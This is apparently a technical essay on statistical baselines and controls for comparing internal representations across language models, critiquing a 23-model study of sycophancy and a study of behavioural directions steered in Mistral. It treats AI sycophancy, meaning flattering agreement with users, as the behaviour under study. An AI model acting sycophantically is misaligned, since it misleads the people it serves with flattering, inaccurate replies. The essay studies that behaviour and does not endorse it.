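Drawing random coordinates avoids that test's independence assumption, because each draw keeps the real correlations among its coordinates. But a selected set can still beat the random sets simply because its members vary together. In the one-factor model with a factor shared by both networks, 66 coordinates that correlate with each other at 0.26 are enough for a score of 0.958, whatever the factor is. So 66 coordinates that all respond to digits could beat the random baseline as easily as 66 that respond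 to sycophancy.

Goeman and Bühlmann concede that self-contained tests have the opposite weakness, finding almost every set significant when many genes are differentially expressed. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis*, a review, cites comparisons in which self-contained tests generally had more power than competitive ones. That power is of little use for language models. Any two models that read the same texts probably have something in common, such as units that respond to passage length, so the self-contained null hypothesis is probably false before anyone selects a coordinate. The competitive hypothesis is therefore more informative to test here, despite the problems with its p-values.

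Mixing the two kinds of test can mislead. Suppose a behaviour-associated set scores 0.55 and a random set scores 0.50, and a researcher tests the 0.05 difference by permuting records. Both scores drop to about 0.02 in every permutation, and their difference almost never reaches 0.05, so the p-value is tiny. This p-value is evidence only that the two models are related. If random sets typically score anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60, then 0.55 is unremarkable. Goeman and Bühlmann describe the same mismatch in GSEA, a popular method that combines a competitive score with permuted subjects.

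### Seven controls

| Control | Null hypothesis | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permute one model's records | The two models' data are unrelated | Each model's coordinates and the correlations among them | The match between texts, and so every shared factor |
| Draw random coordinates | The selected sets align no better than other sets of the same size | Texts, matching and generic factors | The choice of coordinates |
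| Rotate the axes at random | Single units align no better than arbitrary directions | All distances between records | The identity of single units |
| Draw covariance-matched noise | The score depends only on each model's means and covariances | Means, variances and correlations within a model | The match between texts, and features such as sparsity |
| Use untrained networks | Architecture and texts are enough to produce the score | Architecture, tokenizer and texts | Everything learned in training |
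| Select with shuffled labels | The selection method would produce the score with any labels | The method's preferences, such as for large contributions | The link between the selected units and the behaviour |
| Select for another behaviour | Units selected for any behaviour align equally well | The selection method and what the models have learned | The link to this particular behaviour |

A random rotation replaces a space's axes with the same number of perpendicular axes in random directions. Rotating the 66 selected coordinates among themselves would be pointless, because PCA on centred data returns the same components after any rotation. Researchers would instead have to rotate a whole layer and pick some of the new axes, each of which is a weighted sum of all units in the layer.

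Covariance-matched noise consists of random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as a model's activations. If researchers draw it separately for each model, alignment falls to chance, as it does with permuted records. If they draw it jointly, so that it also reproduces the covariances between models, all four alignment scores stay the same apart from sampling error, because they depend only on covariances. The noise therefore adds little to a study that uses these scores, but it is more useful for measures that could depend on other properties of the data.

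An untrained network is easiest to use as a control if its developers published the starting weights. Researchers can then compute the score for the same coordinates before and after training. Without those weights, they have to create a new random network, whose coordinates don't correspond to the ones selected in the trained network.

Wang and colleagues describe a shuffled-label control that repeats the coordinate selection after randomly permuting the behaviour labels. They expect the alignment to approach random levels, but it could stay higher. Suppose that each model has 458,752 coordinates, all unrelated to each other and to the labels, and that the 66 in each model that correlate most strongly with the labels over 6,678 records are selected. These correlations average about 0.047 by chance. The sum of the 66 coordinates then correlates with the labels at about 0.36, and the sums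 from the two models correlate with each other at $0.36^2 \approx 0.13$, although the models have nothing in common. The control reproduces this effect only if both models use the same shuffled labels.

Coordinates selected for another behaviour give the most demanding comparison, because they were also chosen for something the models have learned. Wang and colleagues describe testing repetition charts on sycophancy labels and sycophancy charts on repetition labels, which measures how well a chart separates the labels within a model. For an alignment baseline, researchers would instead compute each model's repetition coordinates on the sycophancy texts and compare the resulting charts between models. They would also have to equalise the set sizes, since the repetition sets are smaller.

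### Four invented cases

In the following cases, each model has 458,752 standardised coordinates, 66 of which form its behaviour-associated set. The researchers selected the sets on other texts, so selection alone does not create agreement. The score is the correlation between the two sets' first components, calculated with the one-factor formula. Its chance level over 6,678 records is 0.01.

- **No shared structure.** Nothing in one model is related to anything in the other.
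- **Generic factor only.** Every coordinate in both models shares 1.5% of its variance with passage length. Neither model represents the behaviour, so the selected coordinates are arbitrary.
- **Widespread behaviour.** Every coordinate in both models shares 1.5% of its variance with the difference between sycophantic and truthful replies.
- **Concentrated behaviour.** In each model, 66 coordinates share 30% of their variance with that difference, and the classifier finds all of them. The other coordinates share none.

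A case passes a control if the behaviour-associated sets score clearly higher than the control.

| | No shared structure | Generic factor only | Widespread behaviour | Concentrated behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-associated sets | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Permuted records, or separate noise for each model | 0.01, fails | 0.01, passes | 0.01, passes | 0.01, passes |
| Random coordinates, or randomly rotated axes | 0.01, fails | 0.50, fails | 0.50, fails | 0.01, passes |
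| Shuffled labels, or another behaviour | 0.01, fails | 0.50, fails | 0.50, fails | 0.01, passes |
| Untrained networks | 0.01, fails | 0.01 to 0.50, depends | 0.01, passes | 0.01, passes |

The table is based on the assumptions that the other behaviour depends on different coordinates and that untrained networks do not separate sycophantic from truthful replies. In the generic case, the result for untrained networks depends on the factor, because they may well have units that vary with passage length but not units that vary with something a model has to learn, such as topic.

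Only the concentrated behaviour passes every control. The generic factor and the widespread behaviour have the same scores in almost every row, although the models share only a response to length in the first case and a representation of sycophancy in the second. When a behaviour is widespread, the random baseline is high because random coordinates carry the behaviour too. If the classifier found somewhat better coordinates, sharing 2% of their variance with the behaviour, the score would rise to 0.57. That is an excess of only 0.07 over the baseline, even though the two models represent the behaviour identically. A small excess is therefore not evidence that models represent a behaviour differently.

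Goeman and Bühlmann point out that a competitive test is impossible for the set of all genes because no other genes remain to compare it with. A widespread behaviour creates nearly the same problem because every possible control set also contains it.

Researchers can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the random sets correlate with the labels. If the behaviour is widespread, the first component of 66 random coordinates would correlate with the sycophancy label at about 0.71. If the generic factor is responsible, the correlation would be near zero. The same check in the 23-model study would show whether sycophancy itself contributes to the random sets' score.

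### Permuting paired records

A permutation test is valid only if the records are exchangeable, meaning that if the two models were unrelated, every reordering of one model's records would be as likely as the actual order. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped records violate this condition and require restricted permutations that keep the groups intact.

Most records in the 23-model study come in pairs, with 3,206 messages each appearing with two replies and only 266 records unpaired. Suppose a component in each model depends only on the message, and so has the same value for both replies. The data then contain 3,472 independent values instead of 6,678, and two unrelated components typically correlate at about 0.017. Permuting single records breaks up the pairs and gives a typical correlation of only 0.012. A researcher who used these permutations to set a 5% threshold would find a significant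 correlation between unrelated components about 16% of the time.

Moving both replies to a message together solves this, with pairs exchanged only with pairs and single records only with single records. The groups may need to be larger if several messages cover the same topic. This doesn't change the conclusion for alignment scores near 0.5 or 0.9, but it can matter for differences of 0.01 or 0.02.

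Researchers also have to decide whether the permutation should keep the order within each pair. Suppose each model's component correlates with the sycophancy label at 0.7, and the components have nothing else in common. They correlate with each other at $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. If the permutation matches each reply with another of the same kind, truthful or sycophantic, the correlation stays at 0.49. If a coin flip decides the order within each pair, it falls to about zero. Only the coin flips test whether the models are completely unrelated, since keeping the order tests whether they share anything beyond the average difference between the two kinds of reply.

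The order-preserving permutation also distinguishes two of the invented cases. The score would stay near 0.50 for the widespread behaviour. For passage length, it would fall to about zero if truthful and sycophantic replies are equally long on average. If a generic factor differs between the two kinds of reply, such as the number of exclamation marks, part of the score it produces would remain after the permutation.

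### Random rotations

An early precedent for this kind of baseline is *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which tests whether single units recur in models trained from different random starting points. For each unit $i$ of one model, the researchers computed its correlation with every unit $j$ of another model $m$ over 100 million tokens and kept the highest value. They then multiplied the activations of each layer of model $m$ by a random matrix and searched the resulting axes for the highest correlation again. The excess correlation is the average difference over the set $M$ of comparison models:

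$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is a correlation with an original unit and $\bar\rho$ a correlation with a rotated axis. Both maxima come from equally many candidates, so the baseline includes the selection effect.

In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units had an excess above 0.5, a threshold the researchers don't claim is principled. The share of units above it was 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* applies the same baseline and threshold at three points during training.

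Suppose a unit in one model has an exact counterpart in a second model's layer of 4,096 uncorrelated units with equal variance. A randomly rotated axis of that layer typically correlates with the unit at $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, and the best of 4,096 such axes at about 0.06, so the excess is about 0.94. If the second model instead spreads the same signal evenly over all 4,096 units, no single unit matches it well, and the excess is close to zero even though the second model contains the whole signal. The baseline therefore tests whether individual units match better than randomly rotated axes, not whether the two models contain the same information.

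In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied exact random rotations to 12 models from six families. They studied the residual stream, the running representation that each layer updates, instead of MLP units. They ran 627 sentences through the models. For each axis of one model, they used some of the sentences to find the best-matching axis in another model, then measured the pair's correlation on held-out sentences.

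With Pythia-160M as the reference for every comparison, the original axes scored 0.27 on average and the rotated axes 0.25. The gap of 0.021 was small but positive in all 12 pairs. Axes from unrelated models would average about zero on held-out sentences, so the 0.25 reflects variation that the models share and that almost any direction in the space captures. A baseline of permuted records would not have revealed this, and 0.27 would have looked like strong evidence for matching axes.

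De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gives the best alignment, and it scored far higher than the original axes. They conclude that the axes are "partially canonical", somewhere between arbitrary and optimal. This upper limit is a useful addition to a random baseline because it shows how much higher the observed score could be.

All 12 pairs include Pythia-160M, so any peculiarity of that model's axes would affect every pair. But a comparison of each of the 12 models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences also supports the result. Random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and every model scored lower after rotation in both.

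They then combined the rotation with an untrained-network control. For five sizes of Pythia model, they compared two training runs that differed in random seed and data order. Before training, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003, not significantly different from zero. By the end of training, it had grown to 0.014. The preference for the original axes therefore comes mostly from training rather than from the architecture.

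The gap could be larger for the MLP units in the 23-model study, because an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately. This gives individual units a special role that the axes of the residual stream lack.

### Covariance-matched noise

The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* uses covariance-matched noise to calibrate a different kind of comparison. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks a model's activation vector into a few learned features and then reconstructs the vector from them. The usual measure of success is the explained variance,

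$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{variance of the activations}}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Always predicting the average activation scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

The post applies an SAE trained on one copy of Pythia-70M to sibling models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The average EV ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer. The same test on random noise that matched the original model's means and covariances gave an EV between 0.94 and 0.98. The SAE thus reconstructed noise, which contains no information about any text, better than it reconstructed a sibling model's activations.

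The author attributes the failure to a rotation between the models' spaces. Rotating each sibling's activations to fit the original model's as closely as possible on the same texts raised the EV to between 0.85 and 0.99. The author presents this as evidence that the models have the same features up to a rotation.

The noise baseline weakens that interpretation. An EV of 0.85 to 0.99 is roughly what the noise scores, and the noise has the right covariances but shares no features with any model. The rotation may have raised the score only by aligning the sibling's covariances with the original model's. To test this, the author could rotate each sibling so that its principal components line up with the original model's in order of variance, without using the match between texts. If that raised the EV just as much, the score would be weak evidence of shared features.

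Another of the post's results needs an untrained control. SAEs trained on different copies of Pythia-70M had features that pointed in almost the same directions, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 between best matches. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the models, because the best match for a given direction among 16,384 random ones in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.18. The features may match because the SAEs all started from the same random weights and moved little during training. Comparing each trained SAE with its starting weights would show whether this is the reason.

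## What a score above the random baseline shows

The behaviour-associated sets of the 23-model study beat the random sets on all four alignment scores, in both ACT and NOC. Getting from this result to a claim about sycophancy takes an argument like the following:

1. Behaviour-associated sets align better across models than random sets of the same size.
2. The two kinds of set differ only in that a classifier selected one of them for its relation to sycophancy.
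3. So the models share an internal geometry of sycophancy.

The study directly measured higher alignment for the selected coordinates than for random ones. Attributing that difference to sycophancy also requires that the two sets differ only in their relation to sycophancy, but selecting coordinates with a classifier changes several things at once.

### The case for a shared core

Wang and colleagues discount high primary CCA scores because random coordinate sets also produce them. They think a meaningful result must also beat the baseline on mean CCA and the full-chart score. Both average over a whole chart, so a single generic direction can't raise them much. Selected coordinates have a mean CCA of 0.515 in ACT and 0.648 in NOC, compared with 0.222 and 0.233 for random ones. The random sets come from the same models processing the same texts, so a factor that affects most units should raise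 their scores too. The researchers therefore infer that "model-wide generic covariance alone" does not explain the gap.

Their claim is also limited. They don't argue that entire charts match, only that each model $m$ has a set of weights $C_m$ that brings a few directions into agreement,

$$C_A^\top z_A(x) \approx C_B^\top z_B(x),$$

where $z_A(x)$ and $z_B(x)$ are the positions of record $x$ in the two charts. The remaining directions are specific to a model or family. In ACT, mean CCA is 0.627 for models from the same family and 0.480 for models from different families. In NOC, the two values are much closer, at 0.677 and 0.639, and the researchers conclude that contributions differ less between architectures than activations do.

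Some causal evidence also exists, but most of it concerns repetition. Amplifying the repetition charts increased repetition in all 23 models. The estimated effects on sycophancy are small. Doubling the activations of the selected coordinates would raise its log-odds by about 0.06 on average, which moves a probability of 50% to 51.5%. In two Qwen models, the estimate is practically zero. The selected coordinates predict sycophancy well, but these figures are weak evidence that the models use them to produce it.

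### Labels alone can align two models

All 23 classifiers learned from the same records with the same labels, which is enough to make two components correlate. If the components correlate with the label at $r_A$ and $r_B$ and have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at $r_A r_B$. Two components that each correlate with the label at 0.885 would then correlate with each other at 0.784, the top-two score in ACT. Two models could therefore reach this score even if their components had in common only that they separate sycophantic from truthful replies.

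A score above the random baseline can show very little. For example, one program might detect sycophancy by counting compliments and another by checking whether a reply contradicts the user. If each is right about 94% of the time and their errors are independent, their verdicts correlate at about 0.78 solely because both are accurate, even though they work in different ways. Random coordinates are usually much less related to the label, so they show little of this alignment. Part of the gap between selected and random sets would therefore appear even if every model detected sycophancy in its own way.

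The published results allow a rough estimate of how large this part is. Let $d$ be the distance between the average sycophantic and the average truthful reply along a component, in units of the standard deviation within each kind of reply. With equally many replies of each kind, the component's correlation with the label is

$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}}.$$

Wang and colleagues report a measure of separation that averages 7.82 in ACT and 8.19 in NOC. When it uses only the first canonical pair, this measure equals $\rho_1^2 d^2$. If they used one pair for sycophancy, as they did for repetition, $d$ is about 3 and $r$ about 0.83 in both spaces. The labels alone would then produce a primary CCA of about 0.69, slightly above the score for random ACT sets. The published values are 0.938 in ACT and 0.974 in NOC, so the first canonical pair would still correlate at about 0.80 and 0.92, respectively,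 among replies of the same kind.

The NOC top-two score of 0.958 is even harder to attribute to the labels alone. Both components would need a correlation of 0.979 with the label, which would put the two kinds of reply 9.5 standard deviations apart. The labels probably account for a good part of the alignment, but the models must also share something else.

The labels contribute least to mean CCA, the score that Wang and colleagues consider most telling. A model's canonical directions are uncorrelated with each other, so their squared correlations with the label add up to at most 1. If the first direction's squared correlation is 0.69, the others add up to at most 0.31. Two NOC charts have about 21 canonical pairs on average, so the other 20 directions typically have a label correlation of no more than 0.12. Agreement on these directions therefore cannot come from the labels, but it also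 mostly concerns something other than the difference between sycophantic and truthful replies, which makes mean CCA the score least specific to the behaviour. The agreement may reflect distinctions within sycophancy, such as agreement versus praise, or something unrelated, such as topic.

### What else the classifier selects for

Many of the classifier's negative examples are tokens outside the stance passage, so it also tends to select units that respond to opinions of any kind. A random set contains few of these units. If they respond more strongly to emphatic opinions than to hesitant ones, their activations will rise and fall together in both models, even among truthful replies.

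The NOC charts seem to have a strong common factor. Their first component explains 30.6% of the variance on average. In the one-factor model with 66 standardised coordinates, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30 between any two selected coordinates, slightly more than the 0.26 needed for a score of 0.958 if both models have the same factor. That factor could be sycophancy, emphasis or passage length.

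The cosine of 0.46 between the first NOC component and the classifier's weights is weak evidence for sycophancy, because a positive cosine was almost guaranteed. The researchers kept only coordinates with positive classifier weights, and a factor that raises the contributions of all the selected coordinates also gives them weights of the same sign in the first component. For example, if the first component weights all coordinates equally and the classifier gives half of them a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 3, the cosine is 0.89, whatever the factor is.

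### Controls for the labels

Researchers can remove the label's effect by scoring the alignment within each kind of reply. For each component, they subtract the average sycophantic value from the sycophantic replies and the average truthful value from the truthful ones, then correlate the components as before. They need to do the same for the random sets. If the models share only the label, the correlation between their components falls to zero. If two components correlate at 0.784 with each other and each correlates at 0.6 with the label, their correlation falls to $(0.784-0.36)/0.64 = 0.66$.

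A high score within each kind of reply shows that the models share more than the ability to tell the two kinds apart. A low score is harder to interpret because, if both models represented sycophancy as a simple on-off signal, subtracting each kind's average would remove that shared signal.

Some coordinates match the labels of the 6,678 records partly by luck, and measuring alignment on fresh records removes that effect. But the fresh records are also either sycophantic or truthful, so coordinates that really track this difference will still align because of it. Researchers therefore need to use fresh records and also score alignment separately within sycophantic and truthful replies.

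Another approach is to select coordinates for an unrelated label, such as whether the stance passage contains a comma. The researchers would run the same classifier, keep the same number of coordinates, and compute the same alignment scores. The label should apply to roughly half of the records and be about as easy to predict as sycophancy, because a more predictable label produces more alignment. If the coordinates selected for commas also scored 0.95 in NOC, the score of 0.958 would be typical of coordinates selected for any learnable property of the text.

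Shuffled labels show what the selection method does when there is nothing to learn. All models must receive the same shuffled list. In the 23-model study, the baseline also depends on which labels the researchers shuffle. If they shuffled "sycophantic" and "truthful" among replies but kept labelling stance tokens differently from other tokens, the classifier could still find units that respond to opinions, and the control might score far above random coordinates. Any alignment above that score would be due to the sycophancy label. Shuffling the labels of all tokens would also remove the preference for opinion units and give a baseline that is easier to beat.

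Wang and colleagues describe a shuffled-label control and a test across behaviours in an appendix, but give no scores for either there. The appendix with the cross-model results reports scores only for random coordinates. The published evidence therefore rules out the possibility that any set of 66 units would align this well, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that any set chosen by this classifier would.

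### Circular selection in depression research

Circular analysis means choosing features for their relation to an outcome and then measuring that relation on the same data. A well-known example from psychiatry is a 2017 study by Drysdale and colleagues, which reported four subtypes of depression found by applying canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to brain scans and symptom ratings of 220 patients. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues, 2019) applied the same procedure to 187 other patients with depression, anxiety or both.

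The scans gave 37,675 features per patient, each describing how closely the activity of two brain regions varied together. The researchers kept the 150 features that correlated most strongly with any of 17 symptoms, then ran CCA between these features and the symptoms. The canonical correlations were extremely high, as in the original study, but they were not statistically significant.

The large number of feature-symptom pairs helps explain this combination. With 187 patients, an unrelated feature and symptom typically correlate at about 0.07. But with about 640,000 pairs, the best 150 features would each correlate with some symptom at about 0.27 or more, even if all the pairs were unrelated and independent.

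CCA then adds its own inflation. For unrelated data with $p$ variables on one side, $q$ on the other and $n$ records, where $p+q<n$, the largest canonical correlation is approximately

$$\rho_1 \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}\left(1-\frac{q}{n}\right)} + \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right)}.$$

With $p=17$, $q=150$ and $n=187$, this is 0.99, even if the researchers pick the 150 features at random.

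Dinga and colleagues point out that the significance test in the original study did not account for the feature selection. As with the choice among mappings, a permutation test fixes this only if researchers repeat the selection in every permutation.

The replication doesn't refute the original finding, because it used a different symptom questionnaire and its patients were less severely ill. About 30% of them were not actively depressed when scanned, while the original study recruited people with treatment-resistant depression. Dinga and colleagues conclude only that the evidence for the subtypes calls for caution.

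Luck is a smaller problem in the 23-model study. Llama-3.1-8B has about 12 times as many coordinates as the scans had features, but the 6,678 records compensate for this. In the earlier example of selecting from unrelated coordinates, luck produced an alignment of only 0.13. The more serious concern is that the selected coordinates really are related to the labels, and neither more records nor a better significance test would change that.

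### Equal size but unequal rank

Sets of equal size can have very different ranks, which distorts comparisons of mean CCA. Suppose two models share one direction at 0.9 and correlate at only 0.05 in every other direction:

| Rank of both charts | Mean CCA |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.475 |
| 9 | 0.144 |
| 25 | 0.084 |

The models share one strong direction in every row, but the score at rank 2 is more than five times the score at rank 25.

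The selected ACT charts are very small. Seven of the 23 have at most four components, so for 133 of the 253 pairs, mean CCA averages four or fewer correlations. Across all pairs, the average number of correlations is 5.7. Wang and colleagues don't give the ranks of the random charts in their cross-model results. If the random ACT charts have many more components, part of the gap between 0.515 and 0.222 comes from dividing the sum of their correlations by a larger number.

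That part could be large. Suppose random ACT charts had 40 components, with a first canonical correlation of 0.667 and each later one about 7% lower than the one before. Their mean CCA would be about 0.22, which matches the published value, but their first six correlations would average 0.56, more than the selected sets score. This example overstates the problem somewhat, because a random chart cut down to six components would have fewer directions to combine and would score below 0.56.

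Rank is a less likely explanation in NOC. If random charts had 40 components, their canonical correlations would add up to $40 \times 0.233 = 9.3$. Even if the first 21 made up the whole sum, they would average 0.44, well below the 0.648 of the selected sets. The evidence that selected coordinates agree in many directions is therefore much stronger in NOC than in ACT.

The full-chart score has the same weakness because it averages over every component of the target chart. The top-two score avoids it by using two components from every chart, but is more sensitive to the labels and to single common factors. Wang and colleagues list charts with a fixed rank of 1 or 3 among their robustness checks, and use them to study fine-tuning. These fixed ranks would also suit the cross-model comparison.

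### Difference or share of the remaining room

The excess of a score $s$ over a baseline $b$ can be expressed as the difference $s-b$ or as a fraction of the largest possible excess, $(s-b)/(1-b)$. Gröger and colleagues calibrate their scores with the second form, but they set $b$ to the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores instead of a mean. The table applies both forms to the published averages.

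| Score | Space | Selected | Random | Difference | Share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary CCA | ACT | 0.938 | 0.667 | 0.271 | 0.81 |
| Primary CCA | NOC | 0.974 | 0.817 | 0.157 | 0.86 |
| Mean CCA | ACT | 0.515 | 0.222 | 0.293 | 0.38 |
| Mean CCA | NOC | 0.648 | 0.233 | 0.415 | 0.54 |
| Top-two | ACT | 0.784 | 0.266 | 0.518 | 0.71 |
| Top-two | NOC | 0.958 | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.92 |
| Full-chart | ACT | 0.473 | 0.215 | 0.258 | 0.33 |
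| Full-chart | NOC | 0.581 | 0.234 | 0.347 | 0.45 |

For the top-two score, the ranking of the two spaces depends on the formula used to compare the score with the random baseline, and a reasonable formula can be found to favour either space. The difference between score and baseline is larger in ACT, as is their ratio (2.9 against 1.9). NOC has the larger difference between their squares (0.67 against 0.54), and its score also covers a larger share of the gap between the baseline and the maximum.

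The difference puts high baselines at a disadvantage. NOC's baseline is 0.495, so its difference cannot exceed 0.505. The share corrects for this but becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 1. With a baseline of 0.94, an increase of 0.018 is 30% of the remaining room. The share also assumes that a score of 1 is achievable. A more realistic ceiling might be the average score for a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which is 0.905 in ACT and 0.995 in NOC. With those ceilings, the shares are 0.81 for ACT and 0.93 for NOC, which reduces NOC's lead by almost half.

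For mean CCA and the full-chart score, the random baselines are nearly equal in the two spaces, and both forms favour NOC. The claim that contributions align better than activations therefore has better support from these two scores than from the top-two score. Reporting both $s$ and $b$ is useful because readers can then compute whichever form they prefer.

A NOC share of 0.92 means that selection closed 92% of the distance between the random score and a perfect one. Like the other figures, it doesn't measure the percentage of the alignment that comes from sycophancy. It would be just as high if the classifier had picked units that respond strongly to emphasis.

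### Ten behaviours in five model families

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) compared whole directions in the residual stream instead of selected units. They studied ten properties of text, including sycophancy, refusal, toxicity and mathematics, in one model from each of the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. For each property, they computed a direction $v$ by averaging a model's internal state over 100 positive prompts and subtracting the average over 100 negative ones.

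Directions from models of different widths have different numbers of entries, so Kim and Han described each direction by its relation to a fixed list of 300 other prompts, which they call anchors. If $h_i$ is a model's state on anchor $i$ and $\bar h$ is the average over all anchors, the description consists of the 300 numbers

$$u_i = \cos(v,\; h_i - \bar h).$$

The cosine between two models' lists for the same property averages 0.79 among the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models. For sycophancy, the average over the six pairs of these models is 0.85. Gemma's directions have an average cosine of only 0.19 with the others.

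This design has an advantage over the 23-model study because the anchors have no sycophancy labels and were not used to compute the directions. If two models distinguished the sycophantic prompts by unrelated cues, their directions would probably relate to the 300 anchors differently. The advantage is smaller for refusal and toxicity, because 80 of the anchors come from safety tests and 40 from collections of toxic text.

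However, Kim and Han report no baseline for the cosines. Independent random directions would have an average cosine of about zero, which is a very lenient comparison. A better control would mix the 200 prompts for a property, split them at random into two groups, use the same split in every model, and compare 0.79 with the cosines between the resulting directions. Those cosines could be well above zero even though the split is meaningless. For example, one group might happen to contain more questions about politics, and all the models presumably respond to politics.

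Gemma's low scores show at least that the method doesn't produce high cosines automatically. Kim and Han picked the layer for each model that gave the highest agreement between families, which could have raised the cosines. This effect is probably small, because they found similar agreement across a broad range of middle layers.

They also trained classifiers on some models and tested them with new prompts on a model left out of training. In the four aligned families, the classifiers picked the correct property out of ten 83% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, which rules out that the prompts all share one generic direction. The classifiers could still be recognising the datasets, however. Mathematics prompts come from a collection of school word problems and sentiment prompts from film reviews, which differ in many ways besides the property of interest. The errors fit this explanation.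 Gender bias and racial bias use prompts from the same dataset, and in Mistral the classifier identified 100% of the gender prompts but only 1% of the race prompts.

Separating positive from negative prompts within one dataset is a better test. For sycophancy, a classifier from the other models ranked nearly every positive prompt above every negative one in all four families. This may be due to an obvious difference in wording. The researchers could check with a classifier that only counts words.

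The study's only random control is in its steering experiments. There, Kim and Han built a direction for Mistral from the other four models and added it to Mistral's internal state while Mistral generated text. They compared this direction with Mistral's own direction and with one random vector. The table shows the change in behaviour between the strongest negative and strongest positive settings.

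| Measure | Direction from other models | Mistral's own direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Sentiment score | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Gender-bias rate | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.09 |

The random vector barely affects refusal, so adding an arbitrary vector is not enough to change the refusal rate this much. For gender bias, the random vector has almost as large an effect as the direction from the other models, so that result is not evidence of transfer. In mathematics, the direction from the other models lowered accuracy from 64% to 3% at the strongest positive setting, but the random vector also lowered it to 14%, which suggests that most of the damage was general disruption.

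Sycophancy was not among the six properties in this experiment. The control also has the same weaknesses as Nadaf's random subspace, since it is a single draw and the model hardly uses the directions in it. A harder test would steer with one property's direction and measure a different property. If the toxicity direction raised refusals as much as the refusal direction does, the models might share a representation of harmful content in general rather than one of refusal. This is plausible because Kim and Han found that the two directions lie close together.
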